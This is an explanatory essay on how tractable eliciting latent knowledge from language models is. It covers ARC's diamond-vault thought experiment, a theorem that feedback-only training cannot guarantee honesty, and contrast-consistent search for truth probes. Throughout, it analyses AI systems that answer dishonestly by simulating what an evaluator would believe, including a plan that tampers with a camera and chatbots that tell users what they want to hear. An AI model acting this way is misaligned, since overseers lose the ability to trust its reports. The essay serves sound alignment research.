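# How tractable is eliciting latent knowledge from language models? The evidence for moving oversight resources into it

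## The problem of latent knowledge and the funding decision it bears on

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it has learned about the world, especially when people cannot check the answer. Latent knowledge is information that a model has learned and can use, whether or not its outputs state it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of making AI systems do what people intend, named the problem in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's report from that month, called the problem central to aligning powerful systems.

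The people, money and compute for work on eliciting latent knowledge would often have to come from scalable oversight, a neighbouring field that helps people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Whether that transfer makes sense depends not only on the problem's importance but also on how the problem works and whether more effort would lead to progress.

### Looking inside the model

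EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the usual way to find out what a model has learned as some variation on "ask the model what it thinks". This method is weak because training shapes a model's answers, like all its outputs, toward whatever scored well. Much ELK research therefore examines the computation behind the output.

A language model is a neural network that uses a long series of arithmetic steps to predict how a text continues. Along the way it computes vectors called activations, which researchers can record. When a mid-sized model processes the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", for example, each layer produces a few thousand numbers per word.

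A linear probe is a small classifier that detects a property by projecting a model's activations onto one direction. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so that a high total might mean "true" and a low one "false". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) compared seven ways of choosing the weights. One of the simplest takes the average activation vector over true statements, subtracts the average over false ones, and uses the difference as the weights. If such a probe also separates true from false statements outside its training data, the activations contain a feature that correlates with truth, though it may not be truth itself.

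Supervised training uses examples labeled with the right answers, as when Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to sums that they had marked true or false. Unsupervised training uses no labels and relies on a regularity in the data, as when contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. The difference matters because ELK is meant for questions that people can't answer, and so can't label.

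### The diamond and the camera

ARC's report uses the example of an imagined building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The building has a camera, and an AI operates it because it has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to control. The core of the AI is a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video looks good.

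Some of those sequences protect the diamond. Others swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted videos look alike, and people rate them alike. But the predictor could forecast the doctored video correctly only if its computation took account of the tampering, which is what the report means by saying that the model "knows".

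More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues wanted to ask the model rather than rely on cameras. They thought a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and that adding sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system was an unstable arrangement.

To do that, developers give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on scenarios in which a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people are confident of the right answer. They hope that a reporter that answers easy questions well will also answer hard ones well.

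ARC described two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator answers from what the model represents as true. The human simulator answers with what a human evaluator would believe or approve.

To make the contrast exact, the report supposes that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables whose arrows show which depends on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and picks the matching value. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. ARC granted that real networks are messier than Bayes nets, but if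 a training method fails in this simple case, there is little reason to trust it in real networks.

Here is how the two reporters answer "Is the diamond in the room?"

| Situation | Evaluator's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond is plainly safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a clumsy theft in full view | No | No | No |
| Training: a theft that the evaluator overlooks | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |
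| After training: a theft behind undetectable tampering | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

When people have checked a question correctly, what they believe about it is true, so the two reporters give identical answers and have identical loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The loss therefore does not favour the honest reporter. The case in the table's third row is worse, because an evaluator's mistake in the training data raises the loss of the direct translator but not of the simulator, which copies the mistake. Training may still settle on the translator for other reasons, for instance because it is simpler to learn, but ARC could not find an argument that it always would.

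The same ambiguity arises for language models. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. The model may have learned to predict whether code works, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both fit the training data, and they give different answers only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The problem can arise even when the AI has no private information. In another of the paper's examples, a drone's operators receive the same laser-ranging data as the drone but cannot interpret it.

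### Why money might leave oversight

Scalable oversight methods help people or weaker models supervise a more capable model. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and in weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels. Oversight improves the judge, while elicitation tries to read what the judged model knows. Someone might move resources from oversight to elicitation because they fear that the judge, however much help it gets, will remain less capable than the model.

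Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats how far AI assistance can improve a person's ability to evaluate work as an open question. ARC's report went further and argued that debate and similar schemes would leave ELK unsolved even if they worked as intended. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain to a biologist why a given protein folds as it does. If so, with any realistic amount of computation, even the best-assisted human still lacks some of what the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates this human then passes every check but fails on questions that depend on the missing knowledge. ARC offered this as a plausible case, which is all its method requires, and did not show that the human would lack much of the predictor's knowledge in practice.

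In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, first author on the 2021 report and now ARC's executive director again, guesses at a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He is hiring people to work on alternatives to those methods, so he is not a neutral forecaster. He also thinks there is a very good chance that existing methods do not fundamentally break down but developers implement them too poorly. In that case, oversight funding does more good where it is now.

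Scalable oversight and ELK are less separate than they look in a budget. Mallen and colleagues present ELK as one approach to scalable oversight, alongside debate, since both assume a knowledgeable model whose behaviour can't be trusted without checking. Moving resources from oversight to ELK may just mean that the same team runs different experiments.

### A tool that usually helps, or a method that always works

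Some people who work on ELK want a tool that usually helps (an average-case aim), while ARC wants a method that succeeds regardless of how the model works internally (a worst-case aim).

The average-case aim requires fairly little of an elicitation method. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can be useful even when it is no more accurate than the model's outputs or the human annotators, provided that its errors are decorrelated from theirs. Suppose a reviewer and a probe each miss one false answer in ten. If their misses are independent, one false answer in a hundred gets past both. A probe that acted as a human simulator would add nothing, because it would miss the same answers as the reviewer.

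The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges training strategies by their worst case. Its researchers play a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" looks for any coherent scenario in which it produces a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing better. One such scenario is enough to reject the strategy, however unlikely it is. In *My research methodology*, Christiano had explained that he wanted to avoid the worst kinds of misalignment "regardless of how the empirical facts shake out". A method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. Arguing on paper is also fast, so the game can rule out many ideas in the time it takes to run one experiment. ARC acknowledges on its website that this approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

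How much a result matters depends on the aim of the research. Mallen and colleagues found that probes could usually recover the right answer from models that they had trained to give wrong ones. This is useful to anyone who wants a second check on such a model. It does not advance ARC's worst-case aim, because it leaves open how a model with differently organised internals would behave. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent *with certainty*. That is a serious problem for a worst-case aim, but not for a team that would accept a probe that is right nine times in ten.

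The SmartVault's AI searches for plans that people will approve. If approval depends on the reporter's answers, the search will tend to find plans about which the reporter is wrong. An average-case tool is therefore most useful when nothing optimises against it. A reporter that errs on one plan in a thousand is an excellent monitor for plans drawn at random, but a much poorer one for plans chosen because they passed.

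### Four questions about tractability

For a funder, a problem is tractable if more work brings a solution closer and people can tell that it does. This definition breaks down into four questions.

1. **Is the goal well specified?** Researchers must be able to tell a solution from a failure. ARC admitted in 2021 that it had no formal definition of "knowledge" and did not expect one until someone solved the problem. It got by with clear cases: the question has a plain meaning, the answer is flatly wrong, and the model correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. Friedl and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still lacked a precise formal framework, and they supplied one. Their framework assumes, however, that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's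 announcement of the 2021 work, the core difficulty is learning how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's, so the formal version sets aside the part that ARC thought hardest.

2. **Do current methods make measurable progress on it?** For an average-case tool this means a test with known answers and a score that improves. A worst-case method has no such score. Its progress consists in surviving attempts to break it, and outsiders have trouble auditing that.

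3. **Can failure be detected without ground truth?** Experimenters know the answers to their own test questions; the eventual users will not. Mallen and colleagues explain that they could not practically run experiments on questions that defeat human experts, because they would have had nothing to measure against. They used harder and easier questions with known answers as a stand-in. Every such experiment rests on the assumption that the stand-in resembles the real case, and a method that gives some sign when it goes wrong is worth more than its test score alone would suggest.

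4. **Would more researchers speed it up?** The comparison is with what the same people would achieve if they stayed in oversight. ARC now works mainly on heuristic arguments, calculations that estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, and one of its researchers sorts the programme's tasks by how easily others could take them on in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Building estimators for new kinds of network is, in his words, "extremely parallelizable", and he would happily hand pieces of it to academics. Extending them to real-world data still takes too much background to hand over. As for mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that arise for a different internal reason than they did on trusted data, he cannot say how it would work and doubts that his colleagues can. Christiano expects ARC to grow rapidly all the same. He puts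 its chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the bet fails there is a significant probability of finding out within six to twelve months.

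## Deciding what a solution must do, and which approaches cannot guarantee it

Friedl and colleagues define "honest" exactly and prove that, under this definition, a large family of training methods cannot guarantee an honest system. This is the closest thing the field has to a negative result about tractability.

### Who can see what

Friedl and colleagues describe the problem with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net like those in ARC's vault example but with three kinds of variables. Chance variables are facts about the world, decision variables are the agent's choices (here, its answers), and utility variables are what training rewards. Arrows show which variables directly affect which. The diagram gives a probability rule for every variable except the agent's decisions. The agent's policy supplies that rule, which determines what the agent answers given what it observes.

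In one of their examples, an AI reports the weather. Its developers can observe the measurements but not whether the sun is shining, so the measurements are observable variables and sunshine is a latent one. The reward can depend on the measurements and the AI's answer. There is no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because developers cannot base a reward on a fact they cannot observe.

In this framework, a training strategy has three parts: a reward that depends only on observable variables, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that uses the data to turn an untrained agent into a trained one. The data come from a limited set of versions of the environment, which Friedl and colleagues call the training distributions. An agent is robustly capable on these distributions if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward in each one. A training strategy solves ELK if it outputs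 a robustly capable agent that answers questions honestly, including questions about latent variables.

### Honest answers and true answers

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it states what the agent considers most probable. Suppose the agent observes *o* and answers *y* to a question about the variable *Y*. The answer is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if, for every alternative *y′*,

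Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | *o*),

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. An agent that thinks sunshine 60% likely is honest when it answers "sunny", even on the days when it turns out to be wrong. The definition ignores confidence, so an agent that is 51% sure of the diamond's safety and one that is 99% sure give the same honest answer. A vault's owner would want to know the difference.

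Friedl and colleagues use the example of a football referee ruling on offside to show that an honest answer can be wrong. His linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they err and he repeats their call, he is honest but wrong because he lacked information. A second referee has linesmen who never err, but he believes they took bribes and overrules a correct call. He is also honest but wrong, because his model of the world is inaccurate.

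If neither problem is present, honest and truthful answers are the same. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that as an agent's performance approaches the best possible across many versions of an environment, its model of that environment must approach the true one. If the agent's observations settle the question, the true model assigns the right answer a probability of 1. Once the error in the agent's own model falls below one half, the right answer is also the agent's best guess, so rewarding correct answers also rewards honest ones.

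Correct feedback also rewards honesty in less capable agents. If a video review checks every call after the match, and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one, he does best by calling what he thinks most likely happened, whatever he believes about the linesmen.

Among other conditions, the equivalence theorem requires that the agent's answer not influence the parts of the world on which its reward depends. A SmartVault reporter violates this condition if its answers determine which plan the vault carries out, since the plan affects where the diamond ends up. Later work only partly extends the underlying result to such cases.

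Economists know how to get honest reports from people who have something to gain. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain why this does not solve ELK. The auction works because the winner receives the object, whereas an AI system has to answer honestly after training, when nobody is rewarding it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add that a language model cannot collect a payment, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Whether the system answers honestly therefore depends on how the behaviour rewarded in training carries over to situations outside it.

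### The impossibility theorem

To study this, Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator forms a best guess about the right answer, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for giving the same answer and 0 otherwise.

The paper's first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the agent, going by what it observes, would predict that the evaluator's answer differs from the agent's own best guess. Random slips are not learnable. If an evaluator gets one yes-or-no question in ten wrong at random, the true answer is still the one most likely to be rewarded. But if glare on the lens fools the evaluator more often than not, and the agent can recognise glare, the wrong answer is more likely to be rewarded whenever there is glare. Real networks are never perfectly optimal, so they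 might not learn a rare pattern of mistakes, but a more capable network is more likely to learn it.

The second result is the impossibility theorem. According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training. The theorem applies when training rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make one on some distribution outside them. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may output one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

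The proof constructs the bad agent using two possible goals, "give the answer that is most probably true" and "give the answer that the evaluator will give". While the evaluator is always right, exactly the same answers satisfy both goals, so the same policies are optimal for both. An agent with an accurate model of the world that pursues the second goal everywhere therefore gets the maximum reward in training.

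In the weather reporter example, an honest agent and an agent that matches the evaluator can give different answers after training. Suppose the evaluator judges sunshine by a light sensor that always reads correctly in training. Both agents then give the same answers in training, so the training data cannot distinguish them. Later, someone leaves a lamp next to the sensor. Both agents also have temperature and humidity readings, from which they work out that the sky is overcast. The honest agent answers "not sunny", while the agent that matches the evaluator answers "sunny", even though its own model gives that answer a low probability.

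Friedl and colleagues class this as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable outside training but pursues a different goal from the one its developers meant to reward. The post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* objects to describing the human simulator this way. According to the post, a human simulator reasons its way to answers much as a person would, without aiming to look good to people.

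The proof holds on either view because it compares only the agents' answers. The disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy. Developers might look for rewards that discourage the wrong goal if the agent has acquired one, but if it has only learned a convenient way to compute answers, they would do better to make the honest computation easier to learn.

### What the theorem leaves open

The formal theorem is narrower than its one-sentence version because it applies only to *indifferent* strategies. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the algorithm may output either. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends partly on what the developers know. If someone showed that gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks, reliably finds direct translators, developers could train on behavioural feedback alone and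 the theorem would not apply. Friedl and colleagues do not claim to have ruled this out, and they offer no solution.

Researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias, meaning that training finds some networks more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Developers can try to strengthen a favourable bias by regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss for some undesirable property of the network. Christiano and colleagues worked through a series of penalties meant to favour the direct translator and concluded that none was sufficient in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then ran a prize contest for new proposals. *ELK prize results* lists several regularization proposals, including penalizing a reporter that depends on too many parts of the predictor, compressing the predictor's state, and requiring the reporter to be continuous.

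A penalty on complexity helps only if the translator is simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to reproduce a person's chain of inference, while the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, so the translator is likely to be simpler if the predictor's concepts resemble ours. If they don't, translating them could take more computation than imitating a person, and the penalty would then push training toward the simulator. In language models, training could also favour either one. They are trained extensively to write what a person would write and hardly at all to describe their own activations, which favours the simulator, but developers also train them to behave well in general, which includes being honest. Experiments can measure which one training favours in a particular model, but such a result would not satisfy ARC's aim of a method that works in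 the worst case.

The theorem also doesn't estimate the probability of failure. It assumes only that the evaluator errs in at least one situation outside training, and it shows only that the strategy *may* produce the wrong agent. That conclusion holds whether the strategy yields an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 or almost never. Christiano and colleagues had made the core of the argument informally in 2021. The 2026 paper by Friedl and colleagues adds a list of the exact conditions under which the argument holds, which makes it easier to see what a new proposal would have to change.

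Methods that read a model's internals change one of those conditions. In the diagram, the reward cannot depend on what the agent believes, because developers cannot observe the beliefs of a system they cannot interpret. If they could read those beliefs, they could reward honesty directly by rewarding answers that match them. Friedl and colleagues say they would be excited to see practical work on this, and give feedback from interpretability methods as an example. However, training that rewards a good reading could also change the activations until the reading is wrong.

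Developers can also edit a model's internals instead of just reading them, and one proposal in the ARC contest was to use the reporter to define causal interventions. In the vault example, a person could take a scene in which the diamond is plainly safe and have the reporter change the predictor's internal state to one in which a thief has taken it, while the predicted video stays the same. The person now knows that the diamond is gone, but a reporter that simulates someone watching the video will answer that it is still there, and the person can mark that answer wrong. This produces correct labels for exactly the cases in which the two reporters differ. However, because the reporter makes the edit, it might change the state in some recognisable way and learn to answer differently whenever it detects the change.

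### Whether there are beliefs to find

All of this assumes that the system has beliefs. Friedl and colleagues try to stay neutral about what a belief is. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model and rely on results showing that a robustly capable agent must represent its environment, "either implicitly or explicitly". That is enough for a theorem about behaviour, but a probe also requires a particular pattern in the activations that carries the belief, and some way to tell it from other patterns that resemble it.

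There may be many such patterns. To predict what a thief will do, the vault's predictor has to represent what the thief thinks is happening, and perhaps also what the guard thinks. If one of these imagined observers is right about every training scene, a reporter could answer from that observer's beliefs and score perfectly. Better evaluators would not necessarily expose this, because the observer might know more than the evaluators and still be wrong about some cases outside training. The predictor might also combine separate estimates from several parts, and a reporter could learn to read only one part and miss the cases where the others outweigh it.

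Other beliefs may not be stored explicitly anywhere. A chess program may have no internal variable for "my king is in danger" and still choose its moves as though it had one, because many small calculations add up to the same effect. To report this belief reliably, a reporter would have to infer it from how the program works. It could instead decode a few easy pieces and guess the rest from context. In ordinary positions the guesses would usually be right, and the training score would not show that the reporter was guessing.

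Herrmann and Levinstein address the problem by setting standards for when a representation counts as belief-like. They look for a mechanism by which a model marks a sentence as true or false and then uses that mark to compute its output. They reject the argument that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans still came to track the truth in some matters. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text.

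They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it treats related sentences consistently, so that rewording a claim changes nothing and negating it reverses the verdict.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects. A direction that means "true" for geography and "false" for biology would fail.
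- **Use:** the representation helps determine what the model outputs.

Accuracy is not enough, because researchers can only test it on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give "true and easily verifiable online" and "true and believed by most Westerners" as examples. In earlier experiments, they tested the method of Azaria and Mitchell, who had reported high accuracy for probes trained on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", with no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann let the probes train on some negated sentences too. But when they tested the probes on new ones such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had detected a property that coincided with truth in sentences without negation.

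Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a belief-like representation should not score both "even" and "odd" as true. However, coherence does not single out truth either. What most Westerners believe, for instance, may be about as consistent as the truth, so a probe that tracked popular opinion could pass the same tests.

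Use seems the most promising of the four for separating a model's beliefs from its record of other people's. Researchers can test it by changing an activation and seeing whether the output changes, which again requires no answer key. This test should work quite well in the vault, because the predictor has to rely on the fact of tampering to forecast the doctored video. It may not work in a chatbot trained on human ratings. Herrmann and Levinstein describe such training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. If it has done so, the chatbot's estimate of what the user believes could drive its answers, and a test of use would pick out that estimate. An elicitation method may therefore need to test use on tasks where success depends on the facts, such as predicting what a program will output, rather than on conversation.

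Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no representations that meet their standards, in which case, they say, describing the models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful. A funder could pay to test this possibility. The tests cost little compared with training a large model, and a clear negative result would rule out probes that look for a single truth direction in the models tested. It would not rule out ELK as a whole, since a model can use information that it stores in a more scattered form.

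### Which projects the theorem counts against

The impossibility theorem counts against any project that promises to guarantee an honest system through better feedback on answers alone. More labels, more careful raters and harder training questions cannot rule out the evaluator-simulating agent as long as some situation outside training can still fool the evaluator. The same applies to debate and other scalable oversight methods when used only to score a model's answers. Researchers who propose such methods need to explain what would make training favour the honest agent, or settle for a high probability of success and show how they will measure that probability.

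But the companion theorem about learnable mistakes is an argument for oversight. If evaluators make predictable errors in training, optimising against their feedback makes dishonesty certain for a fully capable agent, whereas without those errors dishonesty is only possible. Scalable oversight is meant to reduce such errors, so the two theorems together do not favour moving money out of it.

The theorem does not cover probes, experiments on inductive bias or ARC's attempt to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, but these approaches may still fail. A linear probe fitted to human labels has much the same ambiguity as a reporter, because one direction in the activations may track the truth and another may track what the labeller would say, while both fit every label. A funder can reasonably ask such a project what evidence, other than agreement with the labels, would show that it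 had found the direction that tracks the truth.

The theorem also leaves a theoretical question open. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean, without the assumption of shared variables, to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. The empirical work they would like to see is easier to assign to new researchers: benchmarks for proposed solutions, models with deliberately hidden knowledge for testing elicitation methods, and studies of whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

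## Training a truth probe without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which avoids the ambiguity of human labels by training a truth probe from a model's activations alone. Because no one labels the answers, an evaluator's mistakes cannot enter the training, and the impossibility theorem about feedback on behaviour does not apply. Burns and colleagues treated ELK as an empirical problem on which researchers could make progress with existing models, and did not share ARC's worst-case aim.

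Instead of labels, CCS uses the fact that exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true. Burns and colleagues expected few other features inside a language model to have this structure, so a direction that has it would be a good candidate for the one that represents truth.

### The procedure

CCS needs a set of yes-no questions and a language model, whose weights stay fixed throughout.

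1. Complete each question with both answers. "Is 22+59=237?" becomes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No", and exactly one of them is true. This is a contrast pair. Any two mutually exclusive answers will do, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token, which is a word or a piece of one.
3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract the result from each of them. Do the same for the "No" texts with their own average.
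4. Fit a linear probe that gives every text a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.
5. To answer a question, average the score of its "Yes" text with one minus the score of its "No" text.
6. Decide whether a high result means "true" or "false".

The third step matters because the two texts in a pair differ in their last word, "Yes" or "No", as well as in whether they are true. Without the subtraction, a probe could score every "Yes" text 1 and every "No" text 0. Its scores would be perfectly opposite and confident, but would depend only on the last word. After the subtraction, the "Yes" and "No" groups have the same average, so the last word no longer separates them.

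In the fourth step, the probe projects the activation on one direction, adds a constant, and passes the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the direction and constant with the lowest loss. If *p*⁺ is the score of the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the score of the "No" text, the loss for one pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

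confidence loss = [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

Suppose the scores are 0.9 and 0.2. They should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The lower score should be 0 but is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. The probe's answer is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85.

A useless probe can minimize either term alone, so the loss needs both. A probe that scores every text 0.5 has no consistency loss, but its confidence loss is 0.25 per pair. A probe that scores every text 0 has no confidence loss, but its consistency loss is 1 per pair. Burns and colleagues trained each probe from ten random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss, which also needs no labels.

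### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. The datasets covered review sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense and whether one sentence follows from another. They used up to 1,000 questions from each dataset and about nine wordings of each task.

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with zero-shot answers, where the model sees the question without worked examples and its answer is the option it gives the higher probability. Because models often lean towards one option, the researchers calibrated these answers by moving the threshold until half of them fell on each side. As an upper bound, they trained an ordinary probe with the correct labels. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over datasets and wordings.

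| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| **Mean of these five** | **67.2** | **71.2** | **83.7** |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by four points, about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot and the labelled probe. Most of that gain comes from T5, and the average gain across the other four models is under two points. CCS's accuracy also varied less across wordings, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. The GPT-J result matters most today because GPT-J is the only one of the six models built like current chatbots. CCS reached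 61.7% accuracy on it, where guessing would give 50%.

For ELK, it matters more that a probe stays accurate when the model's own answers are wrong than that it beats those answers on ordinary questions. Burns and colleagues tried to induce wrong answers by starting the prompt with questions and absurd answers, one of which placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

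This evidence is weaker than it first appears. UnifiedQA was the only model on which the misleading opening had much effect. An opening with *correct* answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered accuracy without the model imitating false answers. The result also depends on which part of the network CCS is applied to. Its accuracy held up on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. On activations from the decoder, which produces the output, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's outputs. In the method's favour, Burns and colleagues had chosen the encoder because CCS generally had a lower loss there, which can be measured without labels.

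A smaller experiment gives better evidence that CCS can find information missing from a model's outputs. The researchers took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanked-out words. They gave it product reviews with no blanks and put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the text, so the model's output at the last token should have had little to do with the review's sentiment. Classifying the reviews by that output gave 71.6% accuracy, and CCS gave 93.7%.

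The probes also worked on tasks they had not been trained on. After training on Amazon reviews, CCS averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that had learned a quirk of product reviews would not transfer this well. However, Burns and colleagues recomputed the averages they subtracted for each new dataset, so using a probe on a new task requires a batch of unlabelled questions from that task. They did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no existing set-up for such a test.

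### Where labels came in anyway

The sixth step of the procedure is unfinished because swapping the two scores in a pair doesn't change the loss. It is 0.05 whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.9. A probe that is right about every question can therefore have the same loss as one that is wrong about every question.

Burns and colleagues scored each test set twice, taking high probe scores to mean "true" and then "false", and reported the higher accuracy. Choosing the higher accuracy requires the test labels. A probe that matches the labels 35% of the time then counts as 65% accurate, so even a random direction will tend to score above 50%. Choosing separately for each test set could also hide a probe whose high scores mean "true" in one subject and "false" in another, which Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion is meant to exclude.

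The paper proposes a fix that needs no labels, using two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides. If the probe is right, one statement is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false sentence, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The side where the probe puts the "and" sentence is therefore the false side. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) followed up on this idea, using the logic of conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

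The fix works only if the probe can handle compound sentences. *CCS on compound sentences* reports about 500 evaluations in which probes trained on simple sentences mostly failed on compound ones in Llama 2 70B. They did somewhat better in the newer Llama 3 70B. A few questions with known answers would show which side of the probe corresponds to true statements, as long as the sides don't switch on the questions nobody can check.

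Burns and colleagues also used labels to balance their datasets so that each answer was right equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that CCS may depend on this balance, in which case it is not truly unsupervised, and reports that an unbalanced training set can impair it.

Subtracting the averages may explain why. Suppose every true text has the value +1 along the truth direction and every false text has −1. If "Yes" is the right answer half the time, the "Yes" texts average 0, so the subtraction doesn't change their values. If "Yes" is right 90% of the time, they average 0.8, and a true "Yes" text keeps a value of only 0.2. The variance along the truth direction falls by almost two-thirds, and some other feature may now vary more. If "Yes" is always right, the subtraction removes all the variation along the truth direction.

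Results from real models only partly match this reasoning. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained CCS probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for solutions to school maths problems. When every solution in the training set was correct, the probes did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. When every solution was incorrect, they did about as well as with the balanced set or better, which the researchers found surprising.

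Training data is also likely to be unbalanced in practice. Someone who wants to detect malicious commands from an AI agent will mostly have harmless ones to train on. Canavan and colleagues trained label-free methods on datasets in which 99% or all of the examples were safe, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

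Their set-up also shows that current practice still uses labels. They chose which side of the probe to count as true by comparing AUROC, which requires labels, and read activations from the layer where CCS had performed best on the unmodified maths problems. Even with this help, CCS can do poorly on newer benchmarks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used the best layer and the better side for each benchmark, and found that CCS scored 67% on maths problems, 63% on questions that invite common misconceptions, and 53% on comparisons of chatbot replies. The paper's own label-free method scored 10 to 28 points higher.

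### The pairs do more than the loss

The original paper on contrast-consistent search (CCS) contains evidence that the consistency requirement contributes little to finding the truth. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They subtracted one activation in each pair from the other, found the top principal component of these differences, and classified each question by which side of zero its difference fell on along that component. This averaged 70.1% accuracy across the same five models, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Another variant, which looked for a direction that split the differences into two clusters, averaged 70.2%.

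Both alternatives use the contrast pairs without the CCS loss. The two texts in a pair are nearly identical, so once the averages are removed, the largest remaining difference between them is often related to which one is true. The direction of that difference can be quite easy to find. CCS sometimes did well after training on a single pair, although results varied widely between datasets.

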